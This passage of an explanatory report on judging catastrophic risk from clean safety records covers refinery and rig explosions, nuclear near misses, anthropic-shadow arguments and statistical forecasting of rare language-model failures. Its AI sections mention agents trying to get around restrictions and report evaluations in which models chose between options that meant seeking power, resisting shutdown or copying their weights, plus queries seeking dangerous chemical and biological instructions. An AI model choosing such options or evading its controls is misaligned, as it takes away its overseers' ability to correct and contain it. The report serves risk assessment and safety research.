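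Nuclear plants also insure their property through NEIL, a mutual company whose policyholders are its members. NEIL pays its members distributions, which it can suspend, and after a large loss it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium. *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, in Captive International, notes that NEIL has never made such a charge. NEIL still requires members to hold an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so that they could pay one.

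In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly recommends requiring the few companies that build the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised mutual. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that such an insurer would have good reason to monitor its members and pay for safety research. Like the nuclear pools in 1957, it would have to set its first premiums without any catastrophic losses to go on, but it would also lack a physical containment structure like those the pools' engineers could inspect.

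## Low injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon explosions

Oil companies have long judged their safety by how often workers get hurt, usually using the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked. These injuries are common enough for the rate to be informative within a year or two, while explosions are too rare for a count of them to be. Most recordable injuries come from slips, falls and similar accidents. Engineers use the term "personal safety" for preventing such accidents and "process safety" for preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. The Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in 2010, had both been praised for their low injury rates.

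### The refinery with its best injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers parked close to the stack, and injured 180. Contractors had just returned to the trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

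In July 2004 the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. But releases from the refinery's pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. These figures come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The rise is more than six standard errors if releases are independent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, though better reporting might account for part of it. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved.

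BP had other reasons to worry about the Texas City refinery. In 2004 it accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents. Three people died there that year, but a recordable injury rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. Consultants who surveyed the staff reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

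After the Texas City explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel concluded that, at all five of its American refineries, BP had mistaken improving injury rates for "an indication of acceptable process safety performance", as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal.

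### The rig with no lost-time injuries

In 2010 BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. On April 20, executives from both companies were on board, partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time incidents (injuries that keep someone off work). That evening oil and gas escaped from the well and exploded. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf.

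Hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that oil or gas was leaking in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe, the kill line, should have shown the same pressure but showed none. Thick fluid from an earlier step had probably blocked it, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The crew relied on the kill line reading and judged the test a success. They went on replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas.

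A record of falls and hand injuries could not have shown whether a crew would read this test correctly. Earlier near misses on other rigs would have been more useful, but according to a summary of the official inquiry in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, nobody passed their lessons on to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The inquiry, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, also concluded that without major crises the industry had fallen into "a false sense of security".

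BP reported no lost-time injuries among its own staff in the Gulf in 2009. In its safety figures for that year, the lines for overdue equipment inspections and completed studies of major accident risks had no numbers. BP also left out kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can turn into blowouts if the crew doesn't stop them. In March 2010, the Deepwater Horizon's crew took about half an hour to notice a kick in the Macondo well.

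Transocean required everyone on the rig to fill in a card each day about safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. People mostly wrote about what was easy to see, such as a colleague without safety glasses, and some hesitated to write anything because they thought a bad card could get somebody fired. In September 2009 Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's supposedly forward-looking indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

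### How nine deaths fitted into a record year

In April 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our company's history", Gilbert and Tracy reported in *“2010 Safest Year In Company History” Says Transocean*. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* for 2010 gives the figures.

| Year | Recordable injuries per 200,000 hours | Potential severity score | Deaths |
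|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

(The severity score for 2008 is the one Transocean calculated with its later method.)

Transocean's employees worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable injuries. Leaving out the nine employees who died on the Deepwater Horizon would lower the rate only to about 0.70. The severity score was supposed to give more weight to serious incidents by assigning each one points for the harm it could have done. But the maximum was 30 points, whether an incident could have killed one person or everybody on board. The year's incidents totaled 7,133 points, so even 30 points for each of the nine deaths would be less than 4% of the total.

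Safety made up a quarter of the bonus formula for Transocean's executives, who scored 115% of their safety target under it. Because of the Deepwater Horizon deaths, the directors set the half of the safety score based on the injury rate to zero but kept the half based on severity, so the safety bonus came to 67.4% of target. A year earlier, after four deaths in separate accidents, they had cancelled the executives' bonuses entirely. After an outcry, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to the families of the dead, according to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

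### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that few small injuries mean a low risk of disaster comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many took it to mean that minor injuries and disasters have the same causes and occur in a fixed ratio, so that reducing minor injuries would reduce disasters proportionally.

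Heinrich's own claim was narrower, since his 330 accidents were all of the same kind. He counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", so a broken arm could qualify. The safety engineer Fred Manuele has pointed out that Heinrich's case files are lost, so nobody can check the numbers. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found a different ratio, with 10 minor injuries for each serious one.

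Even a stable ratio wouldn't show that removing small accidents prevents large ones. Suppose a plant has 100 recordable injuries a year, 95 from slips and falls and five from releases of hazardous material. Better boots and handrails cut the injuries from slips and falls by a fifth, to 76, while those from releases double to ten. The plant's injury rate falls by 14%, to 86 a year, but the risk of an explosion may have doubled.

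Evidence supports a weaker version of the triangle. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) followed more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years and found that those with a larger number of minor incidents were more likely to have a death later. More severe incidents were better predictors than less severe ones. But most deaths in American mines in those years occurred one or two at a time, often from vehicles, machinery and falls, which also cause many of the lesser injuries. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small accidents are linked to single deaths than that they are linked to explosions.

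Linda Bellamy (2015) grouped about 23,000 accidents at Dutch workplaces by hazard and found that the proportion that were fatal varied greatly from one hazard to another. She concluded that small accidents can reveal the causes of larger ones if both involve the same hazard. For example, a minor fall from a ladder can help to explain a fatal fall, but not a gas leak.

Tired operators and poor training can cause both falls and overfilled towers, so badly run sites probably have more of each. This link weakens when managers concentrate on the injury rate, because they can lower it with measures that do nothing for process safety. A high injury rate can then still be a useful warning, even where a low one is hardly any reassurance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of sites with good process safety have low injury rates, and that injury campaigns have brought 80% of sites with bad process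 safety down to the same level. A low rate is then only about 1.1 times as likely at a site with good process safety as at one with bad, while a high rate is twice as likely at a site with bad process safety.

### The four tiers of process safety indicators

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop better measures. API published its Recommended Practice 754 for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. The practice sorts events and conditions into four tiers.

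| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | The Texas City explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak that hurts nobody and does little damage |
| 3 | Challenges to a safety system | A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high |
| 4 | The condition of safeguards and of the management behind them | An inspection of a level alarm is overdue |

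This is another triangle, but every tier concerns the escape of dangerous material. At Texas City, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years. These were Tier 3 events, but operators did not report them, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. The share of process safety tasks the refinery completed, a Tier 4 measure, had dropped from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

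There is little evidence on how well the lower tiers predict the higher ones. Companies use different indicators in Tiers 3 and 4, so their data are hard to pool, and Tier 1 events are too rare at any one site to answer the question.

Although several of these indicators worsened before the Texas City explosion, this is weaker evidence that they work than it seems, because people studied the refinery's figures so closely only after it exploded. To know how much a rise in small releases raises the risk, one would also need figures from refineries where releases rose and no explosion followed, just as NASA's engineers needed data from the flights with undamaged seals.

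A study of offshore platforms avoids this problem. In *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011), Trond Kongsvik, Stig Johnsen and Snorre Sklet compared staff surveys from 28 Norwegian installations with later leaks of oil and gas. Installations where staff rated safety lower tended to have more leaks over the following year. This partly supports using Tier 4 measures to predict releases, though the sample is small and most leaks don't lead to explosions. Unlike the NRC's precursor scores, the tiers also don't assign each event a probability of disaster.

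The lower tiers also depend on people recording their work honestly. Texas City's completion rate for process safety tasks fell after BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Restoring it might have got more tasks done, but it would also have given people a reason to tick off tasks they hadn't done. The Chemical Safety Board found that on the day of the explosion, workers had checked off critical startup steps without completing them.

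### The shared-cause test

A record of small harms is evidence about the risk of a large one only if the two share causes and safeguards. Kicks and blowouts both begin when the pressure in the rock exceeds the pressure in the well, and the same crew has to notice and respond. Catching 50 kicks quickly is therefore some evidence that a crew can prevent a blowout, but the fact that nobody has tripped on the stairs is almost no evidence of that.

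A minor incident can share a cause with a disaster without testing every safeguard against it. Crews stop most kicks (unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into the well) early, so a long run of successes may never test the last safeguard, the heavy blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The kicks provide evidence about the crew's alertness, but someone has to test the blades separately.

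Suppose an AI developer's chatbot rarely gives harmful answers, and the feared disaster is losing control of an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running commands on a computer. The chatbot's record is weak evidence about control. Refusal training and text filters prevent most harmful answers, while containing an agent depends more on limits to its access, monitoring of its actions and the staff's ability to stop it. The record still has some value because the same training may influence both what a model writes and what it does. It would be more useful to know how often agents had tried to get around their restrictions, and how long the staff took to notice.

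## Eight decades without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. This clean record covers 81 years, far more than any AI developer has, but it comes from a single world, and a bad enough war might leave nobody to record it. Researchers also can't compare that world with another, the way they can compare Waymo's taxis with human drivers on the same streets.

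### What 81 years rule out

If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a yearly risk of 1 in 83, or 1.2%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.6%. The 95% upper bound is 3.6%. If the true risk had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 44% chance (0.99^81) of going 81 years without a nuclear attack. At 0.1% a year the chance would have been 92%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1.

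The starting date makes little difference to Laplace's estimate. Until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, only one country had nuclear weapons, so a nuclear exchange was impossible. Counting from then leaves 77 years and raises the estimate to 1.3%.

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. It estimates the probability of any nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%. The first figure is close to the one from Laplace's rule, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the experts and forecasters also knew about the clean record.

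### Crises, new rivalries and uncertain rates

These estimates assume that every year carries the same risk, but the risk rises sharply in a crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If he was right, and if war would have meant nuclear war, those two weeks carried at least as much risk as 40 years at 1%. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, the former secretary of state, as saying that the United States hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly for fear that the chance of Russian nuclear use might rise from 5% to 15%.

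Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 81 years contained three crises, each with a 20% chance of nuclear war, and that the risk in each of the other 78 years was 0.1%. The chance of a clean record is then 47%, about the same as with a constant 1% risk each year. But the forecast for next year is 0.1% if the year is quiet and 20% if there is a crisis, rather than 1% either way. Nobody could tell from the clean record alone which history was real.

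Exposure has also changed. In a forecasting study by Open Nuclear Network (2024), experts thought a nuclear catastrophe most likely between Russia and NATO, but they spread the risk roughly evenly over that rivalry and four others: China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Some of these have a much shorter nuclear history than 81 years. India and Pakistan have been openly nuclear-armed only since 1998, and 28 clean years rule out only a yearly risk above 10%. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, and 20 clean years rule out only a yearly risk above 14%.

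People are also unsure of the underlying risk, which makes survival more informative. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against treating the years as independent flips of a coin whose bias is known. Someone certain that the risk was 1.05% a year would learn nothing about it from 81 clean years. But suppose the world is either safe, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, or fragile, with a yearly risk of 2%. These are the figures used for the two AI developers, and at even odds they again average 1.05%. A safe world has a 92% chance of 81 clean years and a fragile one has a 19% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 4.7, compared with 1.10 for the developer's five years.

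| Starting belief | Yearly risk before the record | Yearly risk after 81 clean years | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is exactly 1.05% | 1.05% | 1.05% | 65% |
| Even odds of 0.1% or 2% | 1.05% | 0.43% | 23% |

The second row assumes that a safe world stays safe. If the world can become fragile, for example when a treaty lapses or another country builds a bomb, the distant past is weaker evidence about next year.

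### Does the long peace show a change?

The most powerful states have mostly avoided fighting each other since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker treated it as part of a long decline in violence, which he attributed partly to trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war. If large wars have become less likely, that is a reason to estimate a lower risk of nuclear war than the 81 years without one can justify alone.

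Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb disputed the statistics behind Steven Pinker's claim that violence has declined in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), using data on armed conflicts over the past two thousand years. War deaths are so heavy-tailed that the average of past wars is a poor guide to future ones, and wars that kill at least ten million people have been more than a century apart on average. If such wars start at random, once a century on average, there is a 50% chance of going 70 years without one. Pinker has replied that he was describing a past decline and never promised it would last.

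*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether the peace since 1945 is unusual. The data, also described in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the Second World War had 16.6 million. On average, a new war began every 1.91 years.

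Clauset built models in which the causes of war never change. Wars start at random at a constant rate, and their sizes are drawn at random from a distribution based on historical wars. In the many artificial histories he generated with these models, stretches as peaceful as the one after the Second World War were not unusual, and neither were periods as violent as the one that preceded that peace. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

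A count shows why the evidence is so weak. Of the deadliest quarter of these wars, 19 began in the 117 years up to 1939 and five in the 64 years after that. If the 24 wars had started at random times over the whole period, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 years. Even that figure overstates the evidence, since people chose the dividing line because it falls just after the worst war on record began.

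This result doesn't rule out a change. The same counts favour a halving of the rate after 1939 over no change by 3.3 to 1, using the before and after rates that fit the data best. Someone with good independent reasons to believe in Pinker's causes can still believe in them, but the counts alone shouldn't persuade anyone else. Clauset notes that his result limits how large any change can have been. The data stop in 2003, so they leave out Russia's war in Ukraine, which easily counts as one of the large wars.

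### A submarine in 1962 and a false alarm in 1983

Near misses are also evidence. The engineer Martin Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to a coin that has always landed the right way up so far, but has sometimes teetered on its edge first.

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British institute Chatham House, describes what happened on one of them, B-59. American forces dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this plan, but Moscow did not tell the submarine crews. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach his superiors and thought that war might already have started. "We're going to blast them now!" he said. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced. Three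 officers had to agree before B-59 could fire a nuclear torpedo, while the other three submarines required only two.

Savitsky's words come from the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who was on board. They appeared in a Russian book in 2002, so for about forty years the public record of the crisis lacked what may have been its most dangerous moment.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

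### Luck or working safeguards

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents, including these two, and concluded that the world had been lucky. They argue that on several occasions an individual prevented a disaster by using their own judgement, often against instructions. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, however, looked at 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear use.

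Both sides can cite B-59. The message that never arrived and the captain's outburst suggest that luck played a part, while the rule that three officers had to agree was a safeguard that worked as intended. Similarly, Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, or he may have been the first of several people who would all have had to believe the false alarm.

The longer the list of near misses, the less dangerous the typical one is likely to have been. If each of the 13 had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had a 25% chance of surviving them all, which is unremarkable. If all 49 on Tertrais's list had been that dangerous, the chance would have been 0.6%. But a few may still have been very dangerous. Suppose two of the 49 each had a 30% chance of ending in war and the rest had none. Tertrais would be right about the other 47, but the world would still have been lucky to avoid war,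 since its chance of doing so was 49%.

As with the shuttle's O-rings, survival alone can't show how much margin was left. It would help to know what would have happened if the person involved had acted differently. For example, Soviet archives might show whether Petrov's superiors would have waited for radar confirmation before advising a launch.

How other people behave in the same position is also evidence. If officers in realistic, unannounced drills nearly always doubt a warning of five missiles, Petrov was typical and the system was fairly safe. If half of them pass the warning on as genuine, it was lucky that he was on shift. The other submarines off Cuba offer a small comparison. The captain of B-130 also ordered his torpedoes readied, but according to Lewis and colleagues, he did so mainly because he feared that the political officer on board would report any reluctance, so that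 incident was probably less dangerous than it looked.

A third test is how many layers of safeguards the incidents got past. If every layer stops nine problems in ten, there should be about ten times as many incidents that ended at the first layer as at the second. If most incidents reached the last layer, that would indicate that the earlier ones were weak. The published lists can't be used for this test, because dramatic incidents are more likely to come to light than dull ones and governments keep many of both secret. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more cases than those they list, and that little is known about China or North Korea. Even good records might not settle the question, because it is harder to explain why a war didn't happen than why one did. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that historians have read millions of pages on the First World War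 and still disagree about what caused it.

### The anthropic shadow

*Nuclear war anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another possible explanation for surviving so many near misses. It discusses a conversation between Julia Galef and the philosopher Toby Ord about the danger of Cold War incidents. The estimated chances of war seemed reasonable for each incident but too high when added up. The post's question is whether this is because only people in worlds that survived can look back and add up the chances.

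*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed this idea for natural disasters such as giant volcanic eruptions. In its example, the chance of an eruption in a given era (P) is 50%, and the chance that humanity survives one (Q) is 10%.

If 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets have an eruption, and the inhabitants of only 50 of those survive, 550 inhabited planets remain, including the 500 that had no eruption. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, but the true chance of an eruption was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive one, every inhabited planet would have a clean record, however high the risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past frequencies deserve no confidence for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday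 Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival can't show that planet-destroying events are rare.

The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could exist to observe. If the anthropic shadow argument is sound, a clean record is least informative about the worst events.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. The factor of 5.5 describes the record survivors should expect if they already know the risk is 50%. People trying to estimate the risk need to reason from the record to the risk.

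An extension of the planet example shows the difference. Start with a million dangerous planets, which have a 50% chance of an eruption in each era, and a million mild ones, where the chance is 1 in 11. On both kinds, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 eras the totals are:

| | Dangerous planets | Mild planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited | 1,393 | 391,000 |
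| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,600 |
| Share of inhabited planets with exactly one | 39% | 10% |

Suppose an observer on one of these planets finds exactly one past eruption. Among inhabited planets, a dangerous one is about four times as likely as a mild one to have this record, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But hardly any dangerous planets are still inhabited, so mild planets with this record outnumber dangerous ones 72 to 1. The observer should therefore be confident that the risk is low. The ratio would be exactly the same if eruptions never killed anybody and the observer simply counted them.

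The dispute is over whether to take survival as given when estimating the risk. Thomas says that survival is itself evidence of a low risk, and that leaving it out is a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of judging a medical test result without considering how common the disease is. The error can be very large. By his account of an earlier study, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are about a million times more likely if the annual risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. That ratio would fall to 1 if a species needed all of that time to produce anyone able to study its past and the estimate took that much survival as given.

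Thomas uses a health study to show when survivorship bias matters. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The Earth is more like the second case, because nobody picked it from a collection of planets for having survived.

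To test the intuition that observers on Earth are in a special position, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence never depended on what happened on Earth. She could have found a dead planet, so Earth's survival is clearly evidence for her about volcanic risk. An Earthling who knows the same facts about both planets differs from Jill only in knowing "I am the one on Earth", and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect an estimate of the risk. Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* removes death from the example by imagining a planet where each catastrophe has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. The mathematics is the same for people under a blue sky as for survivors, yet it would be odd for them to ignore the colour of the sky when estimating how often catastrophes happen.

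Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the two best-known theories of anthropic reasoning to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random observer in a universe drawn according to its prior probability. The self-indication assumption also gives extra weight to universes with more observers. In Taylor's example, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction in a high-risk world and a 10% chance in a low-risk one. The chances of survival are therefore 1% and 90%, and under both theories survivors have odds of 90 to 1 that their world is low-risk.

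The theories agree here because Taylor gives all the surviving worlds the same population. They can disagree when populations differ, and Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a contested view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Still, the critics have the better case. Anyone who wants to ignore survival needs a consistent theory to justify it, and Taylor's result shows that neither of the two standard theories does so in the Cold War example.

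### Which catastrophes the argument could cover

Even proponents such as Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument only to events that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, that are sufficiently uncertain, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from records on Earth. Asteroid impacts only partly qualify, because astronomers can also look for the asteroids themselves. Ćirković and colleagues focus mainly on natural disasters and note that deep history usually provides little information about dangers that people create.

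The shadow argument fits nuclear war poorly because a war would probably leave survivors. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) argues that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe but would not end humanity, though its consequences are highly uncertain. In the shadow argument's formula, the risk is underestimated by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, where P is the chance of nuclear war over the whole period and Q is the chance that humanity survives one. If P is 50% and Q is 90%, the factor falls from 5.5 to 1.06. Counting people instead of worlds makes the effect larger, but even if a war permanently halved the population, the factor would be only 1.5.

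Taylor credits Michael Vassar with a related point. If nuclear wars were likely and usually left survivors who rebuilt, most people would live after one and could find traces of it. The lack of such traces is ordinary evidence that the risk has not been extremely high.

Q is zero for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, so the shadow argument would apply in full if it were sound. A record without such a catastrophe would then have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The ordinary calculation gives 1.10 for the developer with five clean years, so a regulator who is wrong about whether the argument is sound will misjudge the developer only slightly.

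## Forecasting language-model failures that tests did not show

Suppose a language model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a certain dangerous answer to each request. A developer who tests 1,000 requests before release has a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) of seeing none, yet the model should give about ten such answers over its first million requests. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests rule out only rates above 0.3%, so the model could still give as many as 3,000 dangerous answers per million requests.

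Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to turn up in a test can still happen daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. A test ten times larger can detect failures only about ten times rarer. When OpenAI had its models answer about 100,000 public conversations, a failure had to occur in about 0.003% of responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 30,000 failures.

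### Grading the answers that did not fail

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each query was to produce a dangerous answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it computes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a given sentence gives the chance that the model would write that sentence, even if it never has. If a failure could be worded in many ways, researchers have to sample many answers to the query and count the dangerous ones.

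If a model refuses a query that it had a 1 in 500 chance of obeying, an ordinary test would count the refusal as a success, but it was a near miss. A developer can use that chance, called the elicitation probability, to grade the near miss, much as the NRC scores reactor precursors. The NRC has to rely on a model of the plant, and nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis, but a developer can estimate the elicitation probability by putting the same query to the same language model 10,000 times.

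Even if a model gives harmless answers to all 1,000 test queries, an analyst can fit a curve to the queries' elicitation probabilities, meaning how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer. An empty incident log has no such data.

### Extending the curve to more queries

Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distribution. Heavy-tailed quantities, such as the Pareto losses described earlier, lead to the Fréchet family. Many quantities with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull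 family, and many with thinner tails, including those that follow a bell curve, to the Gumbel family.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −log(−log p)

It then assumes that the highest scores behave as in the Gumbel case. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm follows a straight line in the upper tail:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

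Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. Converting back to probabilities gives the scaling law, in which C is a constant and a is negative:

−log p(n) = C × n^(1/a)

As a made-up example, suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Under the scaling law, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its current value.

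| Number of queries | Forecast chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the one-in-1,000 query had half the risk, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 2.6%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 others would be.

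A second set of experiments concerned misaligned choices. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude two-option questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere.

The table converts their average errors from orders of magnitude into factors. The rival method fits a single bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

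| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query about a substance | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of substance queries above a set risk | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Risk of the worst system prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

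The bell curve forecasts badly because it mostly describes ordinary queries. The forecasts from the top ten are much better but still rough. For the worst query about a substance, they came within a factor of ten 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The errors for the worst system prompt were small partly because some cases were easy to forecast, since a prompt in the test had already made Claude likely to choose the misaligned option. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does without a list of options.

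Most of the substance forecasts estimate the chance that the model produces one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key piece of information. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. When a later query reached a 50% chance of success but no test query had, the method predicted it 75% of the time.

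None of these forecasts reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a forecast six orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but they had no data at that scale to check this.

### When the line bends

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a straight line will fit a real model at the scale of a real test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts as the test and 2,050 as the deployment. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the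 deployment was only about eight times as large as the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum traced the errors to several sources. Random variation in the top test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most worrying source is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, because the line is then fitted only to the other kinds.

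Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would include no such prompt 99% of the time, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the common prompts reveal little about the rare ones, no method of extrapolating from the test results can reliably forecast these failures.

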